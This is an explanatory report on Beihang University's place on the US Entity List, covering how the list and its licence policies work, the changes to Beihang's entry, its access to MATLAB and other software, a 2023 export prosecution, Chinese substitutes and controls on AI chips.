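# Beihang University on the US Entity List and the effects of export controls

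## What is the Entity List, and what does it forbid?

Beihang University is a public university in Beijing that specialises in aeronautics, spaceflight and related engineering. US regulations still list it under its former English name, Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (BUAA). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees China's defence industry, supervises the university. Its engineers work on aircraft, engines, drones, rockets and satellites, partly for the armed forces, and its computer scientists work on machine learning, computer vision and autonomous systems. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry. The other six are Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics,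 Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University.

In May 2001 the US Commerce Department put Beihang on its Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with specified goods, software or technology without a US licence. All Seven Sons are now on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs it, revised all seven entries in one rule, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), and made Beihang's entry stricter.

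The list began in February 1997 as a warning to exporters. According to *Entity List*, a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the first entries were organisations that might divert American goods to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to cover any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The list is a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

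### How a name gets on the list, and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides which bodies are on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these departments can propose a name. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which sets out the procedure, the members vote within 30 days unless they all agree to wait. A majority can add a body, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote.

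One department's objection can therefore keep a university on the list at the committee stage. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President, but that is a lot of effort to make for a foreign institution. Changes that are unfavorable to a listed institution also require unanimity, so every department on the committee had to agree to the 2023 change to Beihang's entry.

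The standard of proof is fairly low. The current regulation, eCFR's *Part 744* in the government's online edition of federal rules, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an entity has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Nobody has to show that the entity broke a law. The conduct need not involve American goods either, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

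The regulation gives five examples of such conduct, from supporting terrorism to obstructing an American check on where exported goods ended up. The examples are only illustrative, and BIS often cites another ground, China's military modernisation. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) gives this as the reason for adding 27 Chinese bodies, including Air Force Engineering University. It covers all 27 in one short paragraph, which mentions hypersonic weapons and the modelling of weapons design without attributing either to any particular body. The committee may well have had specific facts about each one, but a reader of the published rule cannot check them.

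Organizations get no formal warning before they are listed, because the 2018 statute behind the list exempts the rules that add them from the usual public notice and comment. The 2025 additions took effect the day they were published. Only goods already on their way to a port were exempt, and they had to be exported within a month.

A listed party can, in principle, get off the list. Under a rule that BIS (2008) added to the EAR, it may ask for removal or for a change to its entry. It must send the request to the committee's chair in writing and in English, with reasons and supporting documents. BIS estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that preparing a request takes about 15 hours. BIS reviews the request first, and the committee then has 30 days to decide. Its decision is final and cannot be appealed under the EAR's ordinary procedure.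 Every restriction stays in force until the committee has approved the removal and a notice has appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The committee is also supposed to review the list regularly, without waiting for requests, to check whether the grounds for each listing still hold.

### What an entry contains

Each entry names an entity, specifies which items need a licence to be sent to it, and gives the policy BIS will use to judge licence applications.

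An entry usually gives aliases and addresses along with the name. Suppliers must treat an alias like the main name, and a listed body remains listed wherever it operates. It is harder to tell how much of a university an entry covers, since a large one contains schools, laboratories and often companies. BIS counts branches and operating divisions as part of the listed body, so a laboratory that is not a separate legal entity should fall under its university's entry. A separately incorporated company is not automatically covered, even if the university owns it, but a company that acts as a front for its listed owner is probably breaking the rules.

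In September 2025, BIS tried to close that gap with its affiliates rule, which applied each listing to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The eCFR text of July 2026 still contains the full ownership wording, so readers can easily miss the suspension.

The second part of an entry, the licence requirement, can be narrow or wide. The widest form covers "all items subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers*, these items include anything produced in the United States, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled American content, and some foreign products made with particular American technology or software. That last group is larger for listed bodies marked with footnote 4.

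The Commerce Control List names the sensitive items subject to the EAR and gives the reasons for controlling each. Items subject to the EAR but not on the Control List are classed as EAR99, which includes many ordinary consumer and industrial goods. A supplier can normally send an EAR99 item, such as a desk lamp, to China without a licence, but needs one if the customer's Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR.

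Until September 2016, twelve Chinese entries, including the one for Northwestern Polytechnical University, did not require a licence for EAR99 items. BIS was about to remove some encryption products from the Control List, which would have made them EAR99 items that suppliers could send to all twelve bodies without a licence. To prevent this, BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) extended the twelve entries to everything subject to the EAR. The concern was encryption, but the new wording meant that American suppliers needed a licence to send Northwestern Polytechnical any EAR99 product.

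Suppliers also cannot use the licence exceptions in the EAR to ship to a listed body unless that body's entry allows it. These exceptions are standing permissions to ship certain controlled items without applying for a licence, provided that the supplier meets the conditions.

According to BIS, the most common licence review policy is a presumption of denial, under which the bureau refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Other entries call for case-by-case review, or apply each policy to different items. For example, BGI Research, a Chinese genetics institute that BIS listed in 2023, gets case-by-case review for items needed to detect and treat infectious disease and a presumption of denial for nearly everything else. Some entries refer to a test elsewhere in the EAR, such as whether the export would make a material contribution to missile proliferation. If several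 policies apply to one application and any of them requires denial, BIS denies it.

Under a presumption of denial, a supplier can still apply for a license and BIS may grant it, so the policy is not an outright ban. But a firm that expects a refusal has little reason to apply for a small sale, so the policy probably affects suppliers' decisions before BIS receives any application.

### Why a sale inside China can need an American licence

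Suppose a dealer in Beijing imports a simple laboratory balance made in Ohio and classed as EAR99. The Ohio firm knows of no listed customer, so it lawfully ships the balance without a licence. A month later, the dealer sells the balance to a listed university across town whose entry covers all items subject to the EAR. The dealer needs a licence from BIS for that sale, even though both parties are Chinese, the price is in yuan, and nothing crosses a border.

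Two rules produce this result. First, BIS explains that the EAR still apply to an American-made item no matter how many times it changes owners. Second, the licence requirement covers in-country transfers as well as exports from the United States. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines such a transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. If the dealer had been in Singapore, the sale would have been a re-export, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as sending an item from one foreign country to another. The term also covers releasing technology or source code to a national of a third country, even if nothing is shipped.

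A licence is required whenever a listed body is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. The requirement applies even if a listed university is only placing an order on behalf of an unlisted laboratory.

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR extends liability beyond the dealer by making it a separate violation to finance or service an item while knowing that it reached its owner in violation of the regulations. This matters for equipment and software that need regular maintenance, because a manufacturer that learns a listed customer obtained its product in this way cannot simply continue to support it.

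How much these rules deter Chinese resellers is less certain. BIS can fine foreign companies and cut them off from US exports. A distributor that depends on selling American brands has reason to fear being cut off. A small trader that doesn't depend on them has less reason, and BIS will often have trouble detecting a sale between two parties in Beijing.

### What a listing does not do

The Entity List does not freeze assets, although listed organisations are often described as "sanctioned". The Treasury keeps a separate list for freezing assets, the Specially Designated Nationals list. A US company may still deal with an organisation on the Entity List, and the EAR do not in themselves prohibit a bank transfer to one, provided that the payment is not connected with an unlawful transaction. On buying from a listed company, BIS's *Can I purchase items from a company that is listed* states that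 the extra licence requirements apply to shipments *to* the listed party. BIS does, however, regard any transaction with a listed organisation as a "red flag", or warning sign, and advises caution. Some firms will presumably respond by avoiding listed organisations altogether, even in transactions that the list does not forbid.

The duty to obtain a licence falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the item. For most purchases that is the supplier, and a university does not break the rules by being listed or by asking for a quotation. A university can violate the EAR, however, for example by passing American equipment on to another user without a required licence, or by knowingly buying something that a dealer supplied in violation of the regulations.

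BIS does not prohibit a shop in the United States from selling goods to a visiting employee of a listed body. Taking the purchase home may require a licence, and a seller who knows the employee plans to do so has to take that into account. Showing the visitor source code or technology that is subject to the EAR can also require a licence, even though nothing leaves the country, because the regulations treat the disclosure as an export.

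Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software are not subject to the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on sharing them further. They can be made available in an open library, at an open conference or on a public website. A publication can also be sold, as long as anyone who wants it can buy it. A machine-learning library that anyone may download and redistribute generally qualifies for this exclusion, but software sold under terms that forbid customers to pass on copies does not.

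This provision is useful to academics because it also covers work that has not yet appeared. A manuscript, dataset or algorithm counts as published when its author sends it to a co-author, editor or reviewer, in the United States or abroad, intending to make it public if a journal accepts it. An American engineer can therefore exchange drafts of a paper with a colleague at a listed Chinese university without a licence. The exclusion does not apply to some encryption software or to files that a machine can use to make firearms. It covers only technology and software, so a processor remains subject to the EAR even if its complete design is in the open literature.

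## Why was Beihang listed in 2001, and how has its entry changed?

The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, added Beihang to the Entity List on 14 May 2001, together with eleven other Chinese organisations. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University were the only universities among the twelve. Most of the others were research institutes working on rockets or electronics.

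The bureau set three levels of restriction and placed Beihang at the strictest, where suppliers needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items such as desk lamps. The four other organisations at this level were the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, the Xiangdong Machinery Factory and two units of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state rocket builder. At the middle level, suppliers to two organisations needed a licence for everything on the Control List but not for EAR99 items. The lowest level, which covered Northwestern Polytechnical and four institutes, also exempted lightly controlled goods whose classification numbers end in 999.

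The 2001 rule applied to exports and re-exports. It did not mention sales between two parties inside China, which BIS's later rules cover as in-country transfers.

The licence requirement for Beihang was very wide, but the licence review policy was fairly mild. Officials judged applications case by case and had to refuse any export that would make a material contribution to the proliferation of missiles.

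BIS still uses this test for some listed bodies. Under the current eCFR wording, officials consider the end use, how much the item would help someone design, build or maintain a rocket or drone, the importing country's record on non-proliferation, and any assurances about how the buyer will use the item. "Rocket systems" here include space launch vehicles, sounding rockets and ballistic missiles, so civilian space research can also count against an application involving a university like Beihang, which works on launchers and satellites.

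### The official reason

In the 2001 rule, the bureau did not describe anything Beihang had done or mention any weapon, project or purchase. It also did not explain why it restricted Beihang more tightly than Northwestern Polytechnical, when the same missile test applied to both. Beihang faced the same level of restriction as rocket builders, which suggests that officials thought the university was close to the missile programme, but the bureau published no evidence for this.

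BIS gave a slightly fuller reason in December 2013, in an announcement about other listings. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, reproduces the text in *Bureau of Industry and Security Adds 36 Parties to Entity List* (2013). BIS wrote that Beihang was added to the list in 2001 "due to its involvement in rocket system and unmanned air vehicles activities". This still doesn't identify a particular rocket or drone. The wording is very close to the title of the missile regulation, so BIS may only have been restating the legal basis for the listing.

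In 2013, BIS listed five trading firms in Beijing and Hong Kong as Beihang's procurement agents. BIS stated in the rule, published in the Federal Register (2013), that the five had facilitated at least 75 shipments of items subject to the EAR for use at Beihang, but it did not specify their contents or value. In its announcement, BIS called the shipments behind that day's listings illicit, but since Beihang's suppliers needed a licence for everything, some of the 75 could have been ordinary laboratory supplies. The figure is good evidence that American goods still reached Beihang after 2001, but weak evidence that those goods were sensitive.

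Two of the agents, Beijing Tianhua and Tenfine, appear to be closely connected with the university. BIS listed 37 Xueyuan Road, Beihang's address, as an address for both and Beijing Beihang Assets Management as an alias of both. It did not state who owned them.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to all five agents from the start. For the next nine years, this policy was stricter than the missile test that still applied to Beihang itself.

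Beihang's entry cites amendments from 2005 and 2010, but neither seems to have loosened or tightened the controls, since the licence requirement and the missile test were the same in 2013 as in 2001. The dates beside an entry are a poor guide to how much BIS changed. For example, the Federal Register's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2022) shows that Beijing Tianhua's entry gained a second date in August 2022 when BIS only corrected the spelling of Haidian, a district of Beijing.

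### The change of March 2023

On 2 March 2023, BIS replaced the missile-related test for license applications in Beihang's entry with a presumption of denial. It cited Beihang's "contributions to China's military modernization efforts" but gave no details.

BIS revised the entries of ten Chinese universities that day but changed the review policy only for Beihang. The other six of the Seven Sons were already under a presumption of denial, so BIS may have changed Beihang's policy to match theirs rather than because it had learned something new about Beihang.

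BIS did not change the licence requirement, which already covered all items subject to the EAR, but it changed how officials judge applications. Under the earlier missile test, they had to consider what a particular item could do for a rocket or a drone, so a microscope for a biology laboratory would presumably have passed. They now start from a presumption of denial.

BIS still applies the older test to some of the rocket and missile institutes it listed on the same day as Beihang. One is the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, now listed as part of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker. BIS's written review policy is therefore stricter for the university than for this institute. The difference probably matters little to the institute, since much of what it buys could contribute to a missile, but it matters more to Beihang, which also buys goods for teaching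 and for research unrelated to rockets.

The 2023 rule also added ten of Beihang's branch institutes as aliases. They are in Dongying, Hangzhou, Hefei, Ningbo, Qingdao, Shenzhen, Suzhou and Taizhou, and in the provinces of Jiangxi and Yunnan. Suppliers no longer have to work out whether these institutes are legally part of Beihang.

In the entry for Harbin Institute of Technology, BIS printed nine branch institutes under the name of Harbin Engineering University, apparently by mistake. A supplier who checks only for exact name matches could miss an institute because of such an error.

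As of the eCFR text of 13 July 2026, Beihang's entry had not been amended after March 2023. It does not carry footnote 4, which extends a listing to additional foreign-made products. In the 2023 rule, BIS gave footnote 4 to six newly listed Chinese organisations, including the server maker Inspur and the chip designer Loongson, so it probably left the footnote off Beihang's entry deliberately. The listing alone therefore does not require Beihang's suppliers to get a licence for those foreign-made products, although separate rules on advanced chips may.

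### How the changes affect one sale

Suppose the Ohio firm sells its EAR99 laboratory balance directly to a Chinese university for a chemistry course. The firm has no reason to suspect that anyone will use the balance for missile work, a use that could require a licence whoever the customer is.

In June 2001 the firm could ship the balance to Northwestern Polytechnical without a licence, but had to apply for one to ship it to Beihang. Officials would then have considered whether a balance for students could make a material contribution to missile proliferation, and would probably have approved the sale. The bureau estimated that an electronic application took about 40 minutes to prepare and submit, but the firm also had to wait for an answer. It might have preferred to sell one cheap instrument to another customer instead.

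After 20 September 2016 the firm also needed a licence to supply EAR99 items to Northwestern Polytechnical, because BIS had extended that university's entry to cover them. The review policy was still the missile test, so Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical were now under the same restrictions.

Since March 2023 the firm has needed a licence to sell the balance to Beihang, and BIS has reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. The balance is as harmless as it was in 2001, but that now has little effect on the decision. The same applies to sales to Northwestern Polytechnical, which BIS moved to a presumption of denial at some point between the 2016 and 2023 rules.

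### The other defence-linked universities

For 19 years, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical were the only two of the Seven Sons on the list. BIS added the other five in June and December 2020.

| University | Date of listing | Legal basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang | 14 May 2001 | Missile end uses; military modernisation added as a reason in March 2023 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | 14 May 2001 | Missile end uses |
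| Harbin Engineering; Harbin Institute of Technology | 5 June 2020 | Activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy |
| Beijing Institute of Technology; Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics; Nanjing University of Science and Technology | 22 December 2020 | Activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy |
| Air Force Engineering University | March 2025 | Military modernisation |

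The two Harbin universities lost access to MATLAB, an American program for engineering calculations, the same year BIS listed them. BIS has also listed universities outside the Seven Sons. It added Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in December 2020, and Sichuan University and Tianjin University were on the list by the 2023 revision.

The grounds for listing universities have become much broader. In 2001, officials relied on a regulation about missiles. The 2020 entries rest on the general provision for activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, which Beihang's entry now also cites. BIS gave military modernisation as its reason for Beihang in 2023 and for Air Force Engineering University in 2025, and that could include work on aircraft engines, radar, communications or computing. BIS did not state in the 2023 rule how large a contribution must be, or whether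 research with civilian and military uses is enough. A large Chinese engineering university would find it hard to show that it contributes nothing to military modernisation.

But BIS still lists parties on missile grounds. In the same 2023 rule, it listed four companies and one person in China for contributing to ballistic missile programmes, in one case Pakistan's, and made the missile test the review policy for all five. If missiles had still been its only concern about Beihang, it could have left the university's review policy unchanged.

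### What the affiliates rule would mean for Beihang's companies

The affiliates rule is the largest pending change for Beihang, although it would not alter the wording of the university's entry. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027.

While the affiliates rule is suspended, a separately incorporated company that Beihang owns can generally buy EAR99 goods without a licence if it is not itself listed and is not buying for the university. Under the rule, suppliers would need a licence to provide anything subject to the EAR to a foreign company in which listed bodies hold at least 50 per cent. Their applications would face the same presumption of denial as those for Beihang.

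The rule adds up the shares of different listed owners. If Beihang held 30 per cent of a drone company and Northwestern Polytechnical held 20 per cent, the rule would cover the company. If Beihang were the only listed owner and held 49 per cent, it would not. If the listed owners were under different restrictions, the strictest would apply.

Indirect ownership also counts. If Beihang owned 60 per cent of a holding company that owned 60 per cent of a software firm, the software firm would be covered, even though Beihang's economic interest in it would be only 36 per cent (60 per cent of 60 per cent). The holding company would be restricted because Beihang owned more than half of it, and the restrictions would then also apply to any company in which the holding company held at least half.

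A supplier who knew that a company had a listed owner, but not how large the owner's stake was, would have to find out or obtain a licence, unless a licence exception was available. Finding out could be difficult with university companies, which may have several layers of shareholders. Some suppliers would presumably turn down the order to avoid the work. An affected company could ask BIS to exclude it from its owner's listing, but the End-User Review Committee would have to agree unanimously.

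The suspension does not affect companies that BIS has listed by name. Beijing Tianhua, Tenfine and their alias Beijing Beihang Assets Management remain under a presumption of denial. If the assets company holds shares for the university, as its name suggests, the affiliates rule would also cover any company it owned at least half of.

The rule's return may depend more on trade diplomacy than on anything Beihang does. The Chinese business magazine Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reported that the first suspension followed trade talks between the United States and China. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise linked the extension to the truce between the two governments. BIS has also put off considering public comments on the rule until future rulemaking, so it could still change the rule's terms.

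China has used its own export controls in a similar way. In April 2025 it barred exports of dual-use items to 16 American organisations, and later suspended the measure. On 9 November 2026, the day the US extension took effect, its Ministry of Commerce announced that it would continue the suspension for two months from the following day. A ministry spokesperson said this was part of implementing what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, according to *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Both suspensions therefore end at about the same time in January 2027.

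## Did Beihang lose access to MATLAB and other American software?

There appears to be no public report, in English or Chinese, that Beihang has lost access to MATLAB. The widely reported loss of access in June 2020 affected two other universities, Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University. Beihang was still obtaining American software almost two decades after its listing, in at least one case through an illegal export.

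MATLAB is a programming language and software package for numerical calculation, made by the American company MathWorks. Engineers use it to analyse data, solve equations and simulate designs before building them. *航空航天和国防*, MathWorks' page on aerospace and defence, lists uses for MATLAB and its companion program Simulink that include modelling aircraft and spacecraft, designing guidance and control systems, and analysing stability in flight. These are core subjects at Beihang, so losing the software would matter more there than at most universities.

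### How the Harbin universities lost MATLAB

BIS announced on 22 May 2020 that it would list the two Harbin universities, and the listing took effect on 5 June. MATLAB users there lost access almost immediately. *US move a disservice to academics* (Yang, 2020), an opinion piece by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, dates the cut-off to 6 June. A spokesman for Harbin Institute of Technology told the South China Morning Post that the university had learned of the ban that weekend and did not yet know how many students and subjects it would affect (Lew and Xue, *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software*).

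Students who could not log on wrote to MathWorks. According to Dinamalar's *Two Chinese varsities barred from using US-developed software platform* (2020), the company replied that new US regulations prohibited it from "providing technical or customer support" to the two universities. That reply mentions only support, but Vocal's *Going to heaven?*, a weaker source that repeats Chinese press reports, gives a fuller account of the licences. It describes students reporting on 11 June that MathWorks had deactivated the MATLAB licences their university had bought, and an email, apparently from a teacher at Harbin Institute of Technology, saying that the university was in talks with the company.

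Yang also claimed that the United States had barred the two universities from publishing graphs or data produced with MATLAB. The Entity List contains no such rule. Researchers may have feared that a MATLAB graph in a paper would reveal that they had used the program without a valid licence.

On 12 June, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said she was not familiar with the case, but accused the United States of a Cold War mentality and political oppression. She added that no sanction could stop China's technological development, according to *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities*, a report by the state broadcaster CGTN.

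### What Beihang bought

Two weeks later the South China Morning Post reported that Beihang had obtained MATLAB despite having been on the list for 19 years (Lew 2020, *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls*). The article cited online tender documents showing that Beihang had used third parties in China to get MATLAB and Adobe's Creative Cloud, a package of design programs. Beihang's website also listed a MATLAB course.

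Tender documents are good evidence of the purchases, but they do not show whether the purchases were lawful. Kristine Pirnia, an American trade lawyer, told Lew that Beihang needed a licence from BIS to obtain US software lawfully. She thought it "unlikely" that BIS had issued one, but said she could not draw conclusions without knowing the details.

Her caution was reasonable. In 2020 BIS still judged applications for Beihang by whether the item could make a material contribution to missile proliferation. Creative Cloud would probably have passed that test, but MATLAB was a harder case because engineers use it to design guidance systems. Buying from a Chinese dealer did not remove the need for a licence.

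The Harbin universities lost MATLAB within days, yet Beihang was able to buy it despite an equally wide licence requirement. MathWorks may have known the Harbin universities as customers and been able to cut them off by name, but not known who was using copies sold through dealers. This is a guess, and neither MathWorks nor Beihang seems to have explained the difference publicly.

There is little evidence about Beihang's access since then. Its university press published a new edition of a textbook on simulating control systems, 赵 (2025), *MATLAB 与控制系统仿真实践(第4版)*, which MathWorks lists on its website. But a university press sells to readers all over China, so the book does not show that Beihang has a licence. A lawful purchase has probably become much harder since BIS tightened its review policy for Beihang in March 2023.

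### The institute in Ningbo

Beihang and the Ningbo city government founded a research institute in Ningbo in 2018. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export-control risks, found trade records showing that between 2021 and 2023 the institute bought American circuit-board design software and test equipment from an American-owned manufacturer. It also bought measuring instruments from European suppliers.

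These purchases were not necessarily illegal. The institute was a separate legal entity, so until BIS added it to Beihang's entry in March 2023, its suppliers did not need the licence required to supply the university unless the institute was acting as a front for it. Kharon gives no direct evidence that the institute passed any of these items to Beihang. But the two worked closely together. By December 2022 they held 140 joint aerospace patents, and their researchers had co-written a paper on air-to-air missiles, so Beihang's researchers could have benefited from the equipment even if it stayed in Ningbo.

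In a 2020 tender document, the institute warned potential suppliers that it might be added to the Entity List. BIS later listed it as "Ningbo Innovation Institute", a direct translation of its Chinese name. Its official English name, Ningbo Institute of Technology, does not appear in the announcement, so a supplier who searched for that name could have missed the listing. Kharon does not date the individual purchases, and some of those from 2023 may have come after the listing.

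### The prosecution over flight-control software

In the best-documented case, Beihang obtained CIFER, a US Army program much more specialised than MATLAB. CIFER uses flight-test data to build a mathematical model of how an aircraft moves, which engineers can use to analyse and design the aircraft's control system. NASA had hired the Universities Space Research Association (USRA), an American nonprofit, to sell licences for the Army's software.

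Jonathan Soong managed these sales at USRA, and his job included checking customers against the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Castro Valley Resident Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting American Aviation Technology* (2023), he admitted that by April 2017 he knew Beihang was listed and that exporting CIFER to the university required a licence. He supplied the software anyway, through an intermediary that concealed the real buyer. A representative of Beihang helped arrange this, so at least one person at the university apparently understood that the listing was an obstacle.

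The scheme continued until NASA asked about sales to buyers in China. According to the Justice Department, Soong lied to USRA and invented records of customer checks, but confessed when USRA's lawyers confronted him with contrary evidence. He had also embezzled tens of thousands of dollars from licence sales.

Prosecutors charged Soong in September 2022 with one count of violating the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. He pleaded guilty in January 2023. On 28 April 2023 a federal judge in California sentenced him to 20 months in prison and called the offence "a big crime in my opinion, a dangerous one", as Eslinger (2023) reported in *Ex-NASA Contractor Gets 20 Months In China Export Case*.

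In April 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute USRA. The department's *In re Universities Space Research Association* gives the association's prompt disclosure and cooperation as the reason. USRA had reported Soong within days of learning that he had broken the law deliberately, before it finished its own investigation, and it gave investigators evidence from abroad. It also disciplined a supervisor, improved its compliance checks, and repaid the government for the money Soong stole and the working time he spent stealing it.

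Soong's guilty plea is firm evidence that sensitive American software reached Beihang. The case does little to establish how often this happens, because Soong was the person responsible for screening customers, and an honest administrator might well have refused the order. Prosecutors have not published what Beihang did with the program.

### Teaching and the Chinese substitutes

The first accounts from Harbin described the loss of MATLAB as a nuisance for students and a bigger problem for researchers. One student told the Global Times, a state newspaper quoted by CGTN, that the loss hardly mattered to beginners but would hurt people who used MATLAB every day, including researchers who could no longer publish work done with it. Another said classes would not be affected much. Users shared lists of free, open-source alternatives, which listed universities can generally still use under the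 export rules.

A few people made all of these comments in the first days after the cut-off, and state media had some reason to play down the damage. Nobody seems to have surveyed MATLAB users in Harbin since.

Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese telecoms industry association, expected at the time that the loss would be inconvenient only in the short term and would push Chinese companies to develop similar tools.

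The second prediction has proved fairly accurate. Chinese engineers now have at least two domestic alternatives to MATLAB. MWORKS combines a program for numerical calculation with another for modelling whole systems, much as MathWorks pairs MATLAB with Simulink, and it can run scripts written in MATLAB's language. Baltamatica is closer to MATLAB alone. Its developer, 北太振寰 (2025), advertises more than 40 types of plot and support for Windows and several Chinese versions of Linux.

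Some teachers have begun to switch from MATLAB. *机械工程设计分析中MWORKS替代MATLAB的教学改革探索* (2026) describes a mechanical engineering course that replaced it with MWORKS. The paper attributes the change to the bans at some universities and companies and describes it as a trend among colleges linked to the defence industry. *Feasibility and performance analysis of mobile communication system simulation based on MWorks* examines whether MWORKS could also replace MATLAB for simulating mobile networks.

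The published tests are modest. Xiao, Gong and Wen (2025), in *北太天元在微分方程数值解中的应用*, used Baltamatica to solve differential equations with a third-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard technique that calculates the solution one small step at a time. Their results matched MATLAB's, and they recommended Baltamatica for teaching and research. But a student could program this method in almost any language. Replacing MATLAB's specialised add-ons, such as those for drones and aircraft, would be harder, and the test provides little evidence that Baltamatica could do it.

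Students who can still get MATLAB seem to prefer it. Shanghai Jiao Tong University offers both MATLAB and Baltamatica on its software site. In 2026, its *MATLAB* page showed 87,490 downloads and its *Baltamatica* page showed 2,870. Part of the gap may reflect how long each program has been on the site, but it still suggests that Baltamatica is mainly a fallback for people who cannot get MATLAB or worry about losing it.

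Xiang's forecast of a short inconvenience looks too optimistic, since teachers were still rewriting courses around the problem six years later. Zhang reported in *Why did Russian President Vladimir Putin visit a Chinese university* in May 2024 that US sanctions had hindered the Seven Sons from buying American laboratory equipment and software. Their budgets were still growing fast. Harbin Institute of Technology's, for example, rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2021 to 19.46 billion in 2024. Extra money can pay for substitutes and for converting old programs, but not for a MathWorks licence.

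### Has the listing reduced research?

A good test would compare listed universities with similar unlisted ones, before and after the listings. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

The closest study is *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025), which collected 361,573 papers by researchers at the Seven Sons and counted those written with American institutions. These joint papers increased steadily from 2007 to 2019 and then declined, whether the Chinese or the American side led the work. Papers with other Chinese institutions and with other countries kept increasing until 2023. Lu and Xiao attribute the decline to US sanctions, but they did not compare the Seven Sons with unlisted universities or estimate a causal effect.

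The timing also fits their explanation badly. They date the Harbin listings to May 2019, but BIS made them in June 2020 and listed three more of the seven that December. If the decline began right after 2019, most of the listings came too late to have caused it. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical had been on the list since 2001, including all 12 years of growth, so being listed evidently did not stop American researchers from writing papers with the Seven Sons. The pandemic, visa restrictions and wider political tension could all have contributed to the later decline.

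In a better-designed study, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) examined a different policy, the China Initiative, a US programme launched in 2018 that made research collaboration with China more difficult. They compared Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the initiative cut the first group's yearly citations by 6 per cent. Losing American partners can therefore damage Chinese research, but this figure is not an estimate of the Entity List's effect on Beihang.

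National figures also give little sign of a retreat from sensitive subjects. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field after 2018. It fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science, materials science and engineering, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. If security restrictions had been the main cause, the share should have fallen most in the sensitive fields. The number of international papers still rose, from roughly 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025, but the number without foreign co-authors grew faster. Wagner did not separate the figures by university, so the totals could hide a loss at Beihang.

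American funding rules may soon affect joint research more directly than the export controls do. *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (Tang, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper in July 2026, reported that the US National Science Foundation intended to ban cooperation with Entity List institutions on projects it funds, starting in fiscal year 2027. Tang predicted that American academics would also become more reluctant to work with Chinese institutions generally. The export rules can allow an American engineer to write a paper with a colleague at Beihang, but the planned ban would prevent the engineer from using a foundation grant for that work.

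## Can Beihang still obtain advanced AI chips and other AI tools?

Beihang was still buying small numbers of restricted American AI chips in 2026. In April it bought four Nvidia A800 processors, according to procurement records in a Reuters investigation (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). A lawful sale would have needed a licence that BIS normally refuses. AI software is much easier to get, because anyone can download many capable models.

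### Two layers of rules

The first set of restrictions applies to all of China. BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A supplier needs a licence to send a chip above a certain performance level to any Chinese customer, whether or not that customer is on the Entity List. The controls cover Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them, because those factories use American technology.

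BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. In 2022 the control applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore made the A800, an A100 with slower links, for Chinese customers. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which brought the A800 under control too.

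For about a year, Nvidia could legally ship A800s to unlisted customers in China, and some of the A800s now on sale there may date from that time. A dealer would generally still need a licence to supply one to Beihang.

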